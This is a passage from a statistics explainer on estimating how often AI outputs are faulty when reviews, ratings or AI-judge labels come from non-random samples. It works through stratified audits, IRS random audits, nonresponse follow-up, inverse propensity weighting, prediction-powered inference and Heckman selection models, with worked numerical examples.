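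In the running example, the rule assigns 80 of 1,000 reviews to flagged outputs and 920 to unflagged ones, which gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for the overall fault rate. The exact split matters little, since 50 and 950 would also give 1.6. But an even split would give 2.0, slightly worse than the 1.9 from sampling without regard to the flags.

By this rule, Walia and colleagues should probably have reviewed more long reports, which were more common and gave the tool more chances to miss a name. Their 3.3% figure covers only narratives of at least 250 words, and a person checked just 25 reports of that length.

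Oversampling the flagged outputs is much more useful when faults are rare. Suppose only 100 of the 100,000 outputs are faulty, and a classifier flags 1,000 outputs, including 80 of the faulty ones. The rule then gives the flagged group 16% of the reviews, although it holds only 1% of the outputs. The standard error of the estimated number of faults falls from about 100 under plain random sampling to 53.

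Pinterest labels a random sample every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the system. Each item's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant so that no item has a zero chance. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimator divides by each item's probability of being drawn. If the risk score gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

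The company keeps the violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't see how large the problem is. The researchers report that across policies, the estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports. One reason they give is that people don't report content they went looking for.

### Random audits at the US tax authority

Random reviews find fewer faults than targeted ones. In the flagged example, 500 reviews of flagged outputs find about 400 faults, while 500 reviews of unflagged outputs find about 32. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces the same choice with tax returns and has long run two audit programmes. In one, it checks a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year almost line by line to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay. In the other, it audits returns that a risk model marks as suspicious, in order to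 collect money. The IRS trains that model on the random audits and does not use the targeted ones to estimate misreporting.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether a single programme could do both jobs. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, chooses each year's audits as follows:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
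2. The returns with the highest predictions go straight into the audit. In the two versions below, these take up 80% of the budget.
3. A formula converts the remaining predictions into risk scores. One setting controls how steeply the scores rise, and with it how strongly the draw favours risky returns.
4. The method groups returns with similar scores into bins and gives each bin a probability proportional to its average score, with a minimum so that no bin drops out.
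5. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin according to these probabilities and then a return at random from within the bin.

Every return therefore has a known chance of selection. If 120 audits remain after step 2 and a bin with a 25% probability holds 5,000 returns, each return in that bin has a chance of 120 × 0.25 / 5,000, or 0.6%. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator counts each audited return from that bin about 167 times and each return from step 2 once.

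The researchers tested the method on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, which covered about 12,800 to 15,600 returns a year and recorded 500 features per return. They treated these audits as the whole population because they knew the true result of each one. In each simulated year, a method selected 600 returns to audit from the 80% available to it. Results arrived a year late, so all methods selected returns at random for the first two years. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 different subsets of the data.

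| How the method chose audits | Basis of the estimate | Tax found over nine years | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | Audited returns | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | Model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 90% highest predictions, 10% random | Model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
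| 90% highest predictions, 10% random | The random 10% only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring revenue | Horvitz-Thompson | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring the estimate | Horvitz-Thompson | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Choosing only the highest predictions found the most money but misjudged average misreporting by 16%. A 16% error on the official tax gap of $441 billion would be about $70 billion. The second version of Adaptive Bin Sampling nearly eliminated the bias but gave up 7% of the revenue.

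The table also shows that random audits reduce revenue if the operator keeps the two kinds of audit separate. Raising the random share from 10% to 40% cut the standard deviation of the random-only estimate from 37.4% to 20.6%, but it also cut revenue from $41.3 million to $33.1 million. Adaptive Bin Sampling was nearly as precise, with a standard deviation of 24.5%, and found $7.4 million more. More than half of the purely random audits found less than $200, so they also burdened honest taxpayers.

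Counting bias and spread together, the typical error of a yearly estimate was 26.8% for the better version of Adaptive Bin Sampling, the unbiased method, and 10.5% for the model that learned from 10% random audits. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates without a guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public uses. This position makes most sense for a large programme, because spread shrinks as the number of audits grows, but bias may not. An AI operator with a few hundred reviews a month might reasonably prefer the model-based figure, as long as some of the reviews are random.

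The study is a small-scale replay. It drew 600 returns from about 11,000, whereas the IRS chooses from more than 130 million, and it assumed that every audit costs the same. It also left out deterrence, and Adaptive Bin Sampling did not reuse earlier years' audits in its estimates. Models trained on random audits alone found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less than models trained on both random and targeted audits, which is encouraging for operators who already have many targeted reviews. The researchers also suggest using the approach in content moderation, where moderators would remove the worst posts while estimating how common violations are.

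### Faults too rare for the sample

A random audit that finds no faults does not show that there are none. If a share p of outputs is faulty, the chance that n random reviews all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95% interval, which is roughly 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 clean reviews, the fault rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 outputs a month in the running example. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean reviews.

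Detecting a problem can take far fewer reviews than measuring it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people still understand the research that AI systems produce. Some of the audits would be chosen at random or by stratified sampling to make trends visible. If 25% of audits would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. But a typical result would be 4 failures in 17, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 50%. At a failure rate of 1%, reaching the same 99% chance would take 459 audits, so the proposal relies more on risk cues when failures are rare.

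*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the rule of three can mislead. It studies Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. They drew 20,000 real conversations at random, and a language model flagged 800 of them for possible suicide risk or self-harm. The app's safety classifier had already caught more than half of these. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed 80 cases, including 3 in which the chatbot had offered no crisis resources.

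To check for conversations the language model had failed to flag, clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the flags. They found 6 that involved suicide risk or self-harm. The model had flagged all 6, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in each. Using the rule of three, Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of at most 3/600, or 0.5%.

That is a share of all conversations, and 99% of those in the sample involved no such risk. If 1% of all conversations involve risk, an overall failure rate of 0.5% would mean that the chatbot fails half of the people who need help. The sample has only 6 conversations with such people, and success in all 6 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The researchers give a similarly wide interval, 54% to 100%, for the language model's recall. Narrowing it would take many more conversations that involve risk, which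 the operator could get by oversampling conversations with middling risk scores.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when faults are rare. Dobi and colleagues give the formula

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

where r is the share of faults that the reviewer recognises and f is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly marks as faulty. With a true rate of 0.1%, an f of 0.1% and an r of 90%, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the truth. An operator who knows r and f can solve the formula for the true rate. Dobi and colleagues estimate both on random subsamples from the same design, because error rates on a convenient set of examples may not match those on the real mix.

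### Faults that reviewers cannot see

Random selection does not help with faults that reviewers fail to recognise. If 10% of outputs have faults and reviewers recognise 60% of those faults, an audit of 1,000 outputs finds about 60 faults, and its confidence interval of 4.5% to 7.5% excludes the true rate.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested how visible such faults are in a language model that runs on users' own devices. They trained a classifier to separate the model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones using 15 features that a user could see. Given one answer of each kind, the classifier would pick out the wrong one 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A subject expert could do better than a classifier that uses only surface features, but a reviewer who merely reads the answer has little evidence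 to judge it by.

Comparing the model's answers across repeated attempts helped much more, cutting the rate of confident fabrication from 75% to 3%. An operator could give reviewers repeated answers as evidence, but this would not expose errors that the model makes every time. To catch those, reviewers have to run the code, look up the citation or consult a specialist. Checking a random part of the audit this way is usually enough to estimate r and correct the rest.

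The IRS has the same difficulty, since some misreporting is hard to find even in a line-by-line audit. It adjusts its official estimates for this, but Henderson and colleagues left the adjustment out, so their "true" amounts reflect only what auditors found.

### When people in the sample do not answer

Sometimes only the user can judge an output, for instance whether advice about a lease turned out to be right. The operator can draw outputs at random and ask the users who received them, but many will not reply, so the labels again come from a selected group. Suppose the operator draws 2,000 outputs, of which 200 are faulty. If half of the users with faulty outputs reply but only a quarter of the others do, the operator receives 550 replies, 100 of which report a fault. The apparent fault rate is then 18.2%, while the true rate is 10%.

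In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed drawing a second random sample from the people who did not reply and doing whatever it takes to get their answers. Here, the operator randomly picks 290 of the 1,450 users who have not replied, or one in five, and phones them or pays them to respond. If all 290 answer, about 20 will report a fault. Each of these 20 represents five people, so the estimate is (100 + 5 × 20) / 2,000, or 10%, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The operator follows up with 290 users instead of 1,450.

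*A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* applied the idea to a mail survey in two states, where 27% and 39% of people had responded. Even with about 53,000 responses, the researchers could not rule out substantial bias. They drew a sample of 1,300 nonrespondents, roughly one in ninety, and offered them money and a shorter questionnaire. More than 90% replied, and the researchers describe the combined sample as virtually unbiased.

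The usual alternative is to give more weight to respondents who resemble the nonrespondents. As *Survey Estimation Under Informative Nonresponse with Follow-up* points out, this assumes that the missing answers are missing at random. Follow-up replaces that assumption with evidence if most people in the second sample respond. Cost often limits how much effort an organisation can put into follow-up. *Subsampling for Non-response Follow-up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey restricted its telephone follow-up to a random subsample in two rounds and adjusted the weights accordingly.

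An incomplete follow-up removes only part of the bias. If 80% of the users with faulty outputs in the second sample answer the phone but only half of the others do, the operator hears from 151 people, 16 of whom report a fault. The estimated fault rate then falls from 18.2% to 12.7%, still above the true 10%.

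## Weighting reviewed outputs by their chance of review

Many operators already have reviews of outputs that were not chosen at random. If the chance of review (the propensity) depended only on recorded features, they can still estimate the fault rate with inverse propensity weighting, which counts each reviewed output 1/propensity times so that it also represents similar outputs nobody reviewed. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator does this with probabilities the operator set in advance, but here the operator has to estimate them from the log.

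The earlier mix has 60,000 code outputs with 5% faults and 40,000 advice outputs with 17.5%. Reviewers read 1% of the code and 4% of the advice, picking outputs at random within each topic. They find 30 faults in 600 code reviews and 280 in 1,600 advice reviews. The unweighted fault rate over all 2,200 reviews is 14.1%, which is too high because advice makes up 73% of the reviews but only 40% of the outputs.

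### From the log to an estimate

The operator starts by estimating each output's propensity. If topic is the only feature, the operator can divide the number of reviewed outputs in each topic by the topic's total, which gives 1% (600 of 60,000) for one topic and 4% (1,600 of 40,000) for the other. With many features, most combinations are too rare for this to give reliable estimates, so analysts usually fit a logistic regression to all 100,000 outputs to predict from the features whether an output has a label.

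Each reviewed output then gets a weight of 1/propensity, which is 100 for code and 25 for advice. The weighted number of faults is 30 × 100 + 280 × 25 = 10,000.

The operator turns this into a rate by dividing by the sum of the weights, 600 × 100 + 1,600 × 25 = 100,000, which gives 10%. Here that sum equals the number of outputs. If the propensities came from a regression, the weights might instead add up to 104,000, and dividing by the number of outputs would inflate the estimate by 4%. Normalising by the sum often makes the estimate more precise, as Kang and Schafer (2008) note in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, a comparison of methods for missing data.

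Very small propensities are a greater problem here than in a designed audit, because errors in the propensity model distort the weights most when the true propensity is small. If the true propensity is 0.5% and the model estimates it at 0.1%, the weight is 1,000 instead of 200, whereas an error of 0.4 percentage points near 50% hardly changes the weight.

A common remedy is clipping, which caps the weights. In the example, a cap of 50 would halve the weight of each code review, and the estimate would become 8,500 / 70,000, or 12.1%, which is closer to the uncorrected 14.1%. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but removes some of the correction, so an operator who clips should report the result for several caps.

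Analysts often measure the cost of uneven weights by the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

In the example this is 100,000² / (600 × 100² + 1,600 × 25²), so the 2,200 reviews give about as much precision as 1,430 equally weighted ones. With the cap of 50, the equivalent number is 1,960. The formula is a rule of thumb and can underestimate precision. Here the weights restore each topic to its exact share, which removes one source of chance variation, so the margin of error is 1.3 points instead of the 1.6 that 1,430 random reviews would give.

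Finally, the operator checks that the weighted reviews resemble the full log. The most informative features to compare are those the propensity model left out. If 30% of all outputs but only 10% of the weighted reviews are in Spanish, the operator should add language as a feature in the model. The operator should also look for kinds of output with no reviews, where overlap fails.

### The same weights on complaint data

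Users who complain do not pick outputs at random within a topic. Suppose they rate 5% of faulty outputs and 1% of sound ones in both topics, so that k is 5 in each. This produces the 500 fault reports and 900 other ratings of the running example:

| | True fault rate | Ratings reporting a fault | Ratings reporting none | Apparent fault rate | Propensity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5% | 150 | 570 | 20.8% | 1.2% | 83.3 |
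| Advice | 17.5% | 350 | 330 | 51.5% | 1.7% | 58.8 |

The weighted estimate is 0.6 × 20.8% + 0.4 × 51.5% = 33.1%. The plain average was 35.7%, so weighting removed about a tenth of the error.

The operator has made no mistake in the calculation. Users rated 1.2% of the code and 1.7% of the advice, and the weighted ratings match the topic shares in the log exactly, so the final check passes. But the correct weights are 20 for a faulty output and 100 for a sound one (500 × 20 = 10,000 faulty and 900 × 100 = 90,000 sound). The operator cannot derive these weights from the log, because each topic's propensity is an average over its faulty and sound outputs.

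As with the plain average, more data would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure, here 33.1%. More features help only if they account for users' tendency to rate faulty outputs. For example, if users complain about code mainly when it produces an error message, and the operator logs error messages, weighting by those messages could remove part of the bias.

Weighting can even make the estimate worse. In the earlier example where k was 20 for code and 2 for advice, the plain average was also 35.7%, but topic weights would raise it to 42.7% because they increase the share of code, which has the more inflated fault rate.

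### Adding a model of the faults

An alternative to weighting is to predict the missing labels. The operator trains a model on the reviewed outputs that gives the probability of a fault, m(x), for an output with features x, and averages its predictions over all outputs. The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods:

estimated fault rate = average over all outputs of m(x) + (R / π(x)) × (Y − m(x)),

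where π(x) is the propensity and R is 1 for reviewed outputs and 0 for the rest. The first term is the prediction. The second uses the reviewed outputs to estimate how far the predictions are off, with the same weights as before.

The table applies this to the 2,200 reviews, first with correct models and then with crude ones that ignore topic.

| Fault model | Propensity model | Predicted faults | Correction | Estimate |
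|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (5% and 17.5%) | Correct (1% and 4%) | 10,000 | 0 | 10% |
| 20% for every output | Correct | 20,000 | −10,000 | 10% |
| Correct | 2.2% for every output | 10,000 | 0 | 10% |
| 20% for every output | 2.2% for every output | 20,000 | −5,900 | 14.1% |

In the second row, the fault model predicts 120 faults in the code reviews and 320 in the advice reviews, but reviewers found 30 and 280. Weighting the differences gives −90 × 100 − 40 × 25 = −10,000, which cancels the model's error. In the third row, the weights are wrong, but they multiply differences that average zero. The estimate is therefore right on average if either the propensities or the fault model is correct, but this isn't guaranteed when both are wrong, as in the last row.

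Some statisticians have recommended the method for routine use because it gives the analyst two chances to be nearly right. Kang and Schafer concluded from a simulation that, in some settings at least, "two wrong models are not better than one." They tested the method with two models that were plausible but somewhat wrong, on data where the true average was 210 and the average among respondents was 200. The models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models, and the usual diagnostics showed few problems. None of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than simply predicting the missing values, and methods that used inverse propensities as weights performed poorly when some estimated propensities were small.

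The method assumes that labels are missing at random, as Kang and Schafer state, so neither half protects against labels that are missing not at random. With the complaint data, a fault model trained on the ratings learns the inflated rates of 20.8% and 51.5%. The correction is calculated from the same ratings, so it is zero and the estimate is again 33.1%.

Better predictions for each topic would not solve this. Suppose the operator knew the true rates, 5% and 17.5%, and used them as the fault model. The model would predict 36 faults among the rated code outputs and 119 among the rated advice, but users reported 150 and 350. After weighting, the correction adds about 23,100 faults to the 10,000 predicted, and the estimate returns to 33.1%.

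### Correcting an AI judge

Operators can also have a language model grade every output, but such judges make systematic mistakes. For example, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) mentions that their verdicts tend to be too uniform and to avoid extreme categories, and treats this as a measurement error to correct with a small set of human labels.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name for making the correction. The operator averages the judge's scores over all outputs, then adds the average of the human label minus the judge's score in a random sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is the doubly robust formula with the judge's score as the fault model and the same propensity for every output.

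Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 outputs are faulty, and the judge flags 80% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones. It flags 8,000 + 4,500 = 12,500 outputs, or 12.5%. In a random audit of 1,000 outputs, people find about 100 faults and the judge flags about 125, so the judge's rate is about 2.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 12.5% gives a corrected estimate of about 10%. The margin of error is 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the audit alone.

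The estimate is valid however bad the judge is, because the random audit measures the judge's average error, but a bad judge can make the estimate less precise. A judge that flagged half of the faulty outputs and a tenth of the sound ones would widen the margin to 2.3 points, so the operator would do better to ignore it. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the judge's scores by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. That number is about 0.6 for the better judge, which lowers the margin to 1.4 points, and 0.3 for the worse one, which gives a margin of 1.7 points.

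The operator must correct the judge using human labels it was not trained on, because the judge would look more accurate on its training outputs than on the rest. Song and colleagues measured the effect of reusing labels when estimating how house prices vary with income. When they trained a model on 2,000 labelled cases and reused half of them for the correction, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 51% of the time. When they trained on 1,000 cases and used the other 1,000 for the correction, the intervals contained the true value 94% of the time.

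The labels also have to come from a random sample. If the operator corrects the better judge's estimate with the 1,400 user ratings, users report 500 faults in those outputs and the judge flags 445. The average difference is +3.9 points, which raises the estimate from 12.5% to 16.4%. This is much closer to the truth than 35.7%, because selection distorts the correction less when the judge recognises most faults, but it is less accurate than the uncorrected 12.5%.

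Song and colleagues ran a similar test on the house prices. They made homes above a price cut-off 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label, which resembles a response ratio of that size. Every method they tried was biased, including the one that ignored predictions, and the bias generally grew with the multiplier.

### Sending reviewers where the judge is unsure

An operator that controls the reviews can also review more of the outputs that the judge is likely to get wrong. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes using a model's uncertainty to set each item's chance of receiving a label. The estimator is again the doubly robust one, but the operator sets the propensities and so doesn't need to estimate them with a model that could be wrong. Prediction-powered inference is the special case where every item has the same chance of receiving a label.

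The margin of error is smallest when an output's chance of review is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. In the example, the judge is wrong about 36% of the outputs it flags and 2.3% of those it passes. The square roots are 0.60 and 0.15, so a flagged output should be about four times as likely to be reviewed as a passed one. Of 1,000 reviews, about 360 would then go to flagged outputs and 640 to the rest, which cuts the margin of error from 1.6 to 1.3 points.

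Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US election. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging with a given precision, it needed over 85% fewer answers than random sampling without a model. It needed about 25% fewer than random sampling that used the same model's predictions, so most of the benefit came from the predictions rather than from choosing whom to ask. That choice mattered more on census data, where it reduced the number of answers needed by over 60%.

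When a model is confident but wrong, some faulty outputs get a tiny chance of review, and any that are reviewed carry enormous weights. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing in a uniform rule, so that no output's chance of review falls near zero. Two later papers still treat poor uncertainty scores as the method's main weakness. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes a more cautious sampling rule, and Ma and Candès (2026) learn the rule from data in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*.

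Reviewing only the most uncertain outputs violates overlap, the requirement that every output have some chance of review. As *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) points out, there is then no unbiased estimate for the unreviewed outputs without further assumptions.

### How much the extra machinery adds

A much simpler way to use a judge's scores is to sort the outputs into groups by score, review a random sample from each group, and weight the groups by size. In the example, the operator reviews 125 flagged outputs and 875 others. The margin of error is 1.4 points, the same as with PPI++ and nearly as small as with active inference.

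Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on real human labels in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used three collections of human preferences between AI answers, and a fourth collection in which people judged whether answers from 19 question-answering systems were supported by the cited evidence. Each system answered the same 1,000 questions. The researchers hid the labels, used each method to obtain about a quarter of them, and compared the resulting estimate with the average over all the labels.

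Sorting the items into ten groups by score produced most of the gain. Without it, the squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and nearly three times as high for one of the question-answering systems. After sorting, the best possible linear correction with the judge's scores reduced the squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. A robust form of active inference beat its own random-sampling control for 18 of the 19 systems but beat the simple grouped average for only 4.

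The baseline therefore matters when reading other results. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports up to 28% less squared error than uniform sampling with 70 labels, but uniform sampling is the easier method to beat.

Giving more labels to the groups where the judge seemed unsure halved the squared error for one system but raised it by 72% for another. In the second case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top group were well supported, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to 5, although people had accepted only 77% of those answers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. This is sound advice if the operator has evidence of where that is, but the judge's own confidence is weak evidence.

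Liu and colleagues also tried learning the split from a first batch of labels. One version did better than a split based on scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with the simple grouped average, and their results support that.

### Weights in training

Operators also train fault classifiers on reviewed outputs, and may pick the outputs that would teach the classifier most, a practice called active learning. The training set then contains too many unusual cases, and the obvious correction is to weight each example by the inverse of its chance of selection. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) proved in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* that a learner using these weights eventually finds the best classifier of the type it can represent, provided that every example's chance of selection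 stays above a fixed minimum. They describe controlling the variance as the biggest challenge.

Their method decides on each example as it arrives. An operator more often has a fixed pool and labels each output at most once, so the chances change after every draw. In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) derived weights for this case. If the operator labels M of N outputs, and the one it labelled in the m-th draw had probability q of being the next choice, its weight is

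1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

If all unlabelled outputs have the same chance of being picked at each draw, every weight is 1. Suppose the operator labels 1,000 of 100,000 outputs. The first output picked gets a weight of 0.21 if it had five times the average chance, and almost 5 if it had a fifth of the average chance. The average loss with these weights is an unbiased estimate of the loss on all outputs, as long as every unlabelled output has some chance of being picked at each draw.

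The weights helped linear regression learn a line close to the one it would have learned from the whole pool, but they did not help neural networks. Farquhar and colleagues trained a network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and it was slightly less accurate on new images with the weights than without them. The weights also gave similar or slightly worse results on other image data and with another type of network, even though they removed the bias from the estimated loss.

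They attribute this to two errors that had been cancelling out. Active learning favours hard examples, which makes the loss look too high. Overfitting, where a model fits its training examples better than new ones, makes it look too low. Removing only the first error leaves the second in place.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, using a kind of network that overfits less. If the explanation were right, the weights should have helped. The networks did overfit less across nine datasets, but on the datasets they highlight, the weights made almost no difference to performance on new data. They suggest instead that uneven weights increase variance about as much as they reduce bias, though they did not test this directly.

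There is also a more basic reason to expect weights to help a flexible model little. If selection depends only on recorded features, outputs with the same features have the same fault rate whether or not they were reviewed, so a model flexible enough to learn that rate everywhere has no bias to correct. Weights matter more when fitting a straight line, which can't match the rate in every region, because they determine which regions influence the fit most.

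Evaluation is different because the operator needs an average over all outputs, not a prediction for each. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights for testing a finished model, when overfitting is no longer an issue. But the operator sets the weights for early draws when it knows least about where the model fails. According to *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), it cannot revise them later, and bad ones can greatly increase the variance of the final estimate.

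## Modelling review and quality together

A selection model is meant to correct the kind of complaint data on which weighting fails. It describes both how good an output is and whether anybody labels it, and allows the unrecorded influences on the two to be correlated. It needs stronger assumptions than weighting, but it can use the randomised prompts described earlier to estimate quality across all outputs.

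The standard version comes from the economist James Heckman. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977), a working paper published as a journal article in 1979, studied the wages and working hours of 1,735 married women. Only 812 had worked in 1966, so there was no record of what the others could have earned. If women who could expect good pay were more likely to take a job, the average wage among workers would overstate what a randomly chosen woman could earn. Unrated outputs pose the same problem, because their quality is unrecorded and may differ systematically from that of rated outputs.

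### Two equations and a correction term

Suppose users rate outputs on a numerical scale. The model has one equation for quality and one for the user's willingness to rate:

quality = β·x + ε

willingness = γ·z + τ

Here x is the recorded features that affect quality, z is the recorded features that affect whether users respond, and ε and τ are the unrecorded influences on quality and willingness, respectively. A user gives a rating if willingness is above zero. The model assumes that ε and τ follow a joint normal distribution, so each has a bell curve and the average of one changes linearly with the other. The standard deviation of τ is set to 1, that of ε is σ, and their correlation is ρ. If ρ is 0, the labels are missing at random. If ρ is negative, users are more likely to rate outputs that are worse than expected from their recorded features.

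The correction follows in a few steps. Joint normality means that ε splits into two parts:

ε = ρσ·τ + a remainder unrelated to τ.

Whether a user responds depends on τ but not on the remainder, so the remainder still averages zero among the rated outputs. That leaves the average of τ among outputs where τ exceeds −γ·z. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this average is

λ = φ(γ·z) / Φ(γ·z),

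where φ is the height of the curve at γ·z and Φ is the area to the left of that point, which is also the probability of a response. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. Putting the pieces together gives

average quality of rated outputs = β·x + ρσ·λ.

λ is larger when fewer users respond. It is 2.42 at a response rate of 2% and 0.80 at 50%, and it approaches 0 as the rate approaches 100%. Heckman showed that an ordinary regression on the selected cases goes wrong because it omits a relevant variable, λ. An analyst who can calculate λ can add it to the regression.

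### A worked example with a randomised prompt

Let true quality have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be −0.5. A coin toss again decides whether the operator asks for a rating. 2% of users respond without being asked, and 20% respond when asked. If the operator doesn't ask, an answer one standard deviation below average has a 3.6% chance of being rated, compared with 0.16% for an answer one standard deviation above. If the operator asks, the chances are 35% and 6%.

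| | Share of outputs rated | λ | Average rated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 2% | 2.42 | −1.21 |
| Prompt | 20% | 1.40 | −0.70 |

True quality is the same in both groups, apart from chance, so the gap between the two averages comes from selection. By the formula, the two points lie on a straight line whose slope is ρσ and whose height at λ = 0 is the true mean. The slope is (−1.21 + 0.70) / (2.42 − 1.40), or −0.5. Extending the line from the second point to λ = 0 gives −0.70 + 0.5 × 1.40 = 0, which is the correct answer.

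The prompt works as an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects whether an output gets a label but not how good the output is. It supplies the second point needed to determine the line's slope, since a line of any slope would fit the first point alone.

Bailey (2018) points out in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response* that a higher rating from a group that seldom responds always raises the estimate under weighting, but can lower it in a selection model. For example, if the unprompted ratings had averaged −1.11 instead of −1.21, the selection model's estimated mean would have fallen from 0 to −0.14, because a smaller gap between the groups implies less selection to correct for.

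The correction needs a lot of data. If each group has 50,000 outputs, the operator gets 11,000 ratings in all, and the estimated mean has a margin of error of about 0.09. A random audit of 500 outputs would give the same margin without assuming anything about why users respond.

It also magnifies small violations of the exclusion restriction. Suppose the prompt annoys people, so they score every answer 0.1 lower when asked. The prompted average becomes −0.80 and the estimated mean becomes −0.24, more than doubling the error. The prompt must also make everyone readier to respond without changing how readiness relates to quality. If it mostly draws in people who press a button at random to make the box disappear, ρ will differ between the groups and a single line will not describe both.

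Even with a perfect prompt, the operator has to extrapolate from a 20% response rate to 100%, and the normality assumption determines the shape of the curve in between. A more general version of the model, which Bailey credits to Das, Newey and Vella, replaces λ with powers of the response probability. With two response rates, the operator can fit only the first power, which gives a straight line in the response rate. That line also passes through both averages exactly, but it puts the true mean at 1.57 instead of 0.

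Data at more response rates would help to choose between the two curves. If half of the users responded to a more prominent prompt, the normal model would predict an average rating of −0.40 in that group, while the straight line would predict +0.15. An operator who plans to use a selection model should therefore randomly assign users to several versions of the prompt, including at least one designed to get as many responses as possible.

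### Fitting the model

With many features, the two-step procedure goes as follows:

1. Fit a probit regression, which models the probability of a response as Φ(γ·z), to all outputs, rated and unrated. The prompt is one of the features in z.
2. Use the fitted γ to calculate λ for every rated output.
3. Regress the ratings on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the others estimate β.
4. Correct the standard errors. The usual ones are wrong because λ is itself an estimate and because selection makes the spread of ε vary from output to output.

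The average of β·x over all outputs, including the unrated ones, is then the estimate of overall quality.

The alternative is maximum likelihood, which fits both equations at once by finding the parameters that make the whole log as probable as possible. An unrated output contributes the probability of no response, 1 − Φ(γ·z). A rated output with rating y contributes

(1/σ) φ(e) × Φ((γ·z + ρe) / √(1 − ρ²)), where e = (y − β·x)/σ.

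The first part is the probability density of that rating among all outputs, and the second is the chance that a user would respond to an output of that quality.

*Econometrics I 19*, a set of lecture slides from NYU Stern, describes the two-step method as simple but inefficient. Maximum likelihood is more precise if the errors really are normal, but it relies more on that assumption. In *Is the Magic Still There?*, a review of how criminologists use the model, Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) add that maximum likelihood may fail to find a solution when there is no exclusion restriction, whereas the two-step method nearly always produces estimates. They consider this only partly an advantage, because a failure at least alerts the analyst. Packages such as Stata offer both methods.

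### Yes-or-no labels

The two-step method does not suit most oversight labels, because they are verdicts instead of scores and the method's second step is a linear regression. Bushway and colleagues warn that adding λ to a logistic regression has no comparable justification. The usual replacement is a bivariate probit. It assumes that each output has an unobserved severity, that the output counts as faulty when severity passes a threshold, and that severity and willingness to rate have jointly normal errors. The analyst estimates all the parameters together by maximum likelihood, using the probabilities of the three possible outcomes: no label, a label of faulty, and a label of not faulty.

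In the earlier coin-toss example, each group had 50,000 outputs. Users rated 250 faulty and 450 sound outputs without a prompt, and 2,000 faulty and 9,000 sound outputs with one. The bivariate probit has four unknowns here (the fault rate, the correlation and a response rate for each group). Solving for them from the four counts gives a correlation of 0.42 and a fault rate of 7.9%. The true fault rate is 10%, and the raw average over all the ratings is 19.2%.

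The remaining error comes from the normality assumption. As before, the counts fix only the ratio between the two k's, at 2.5:

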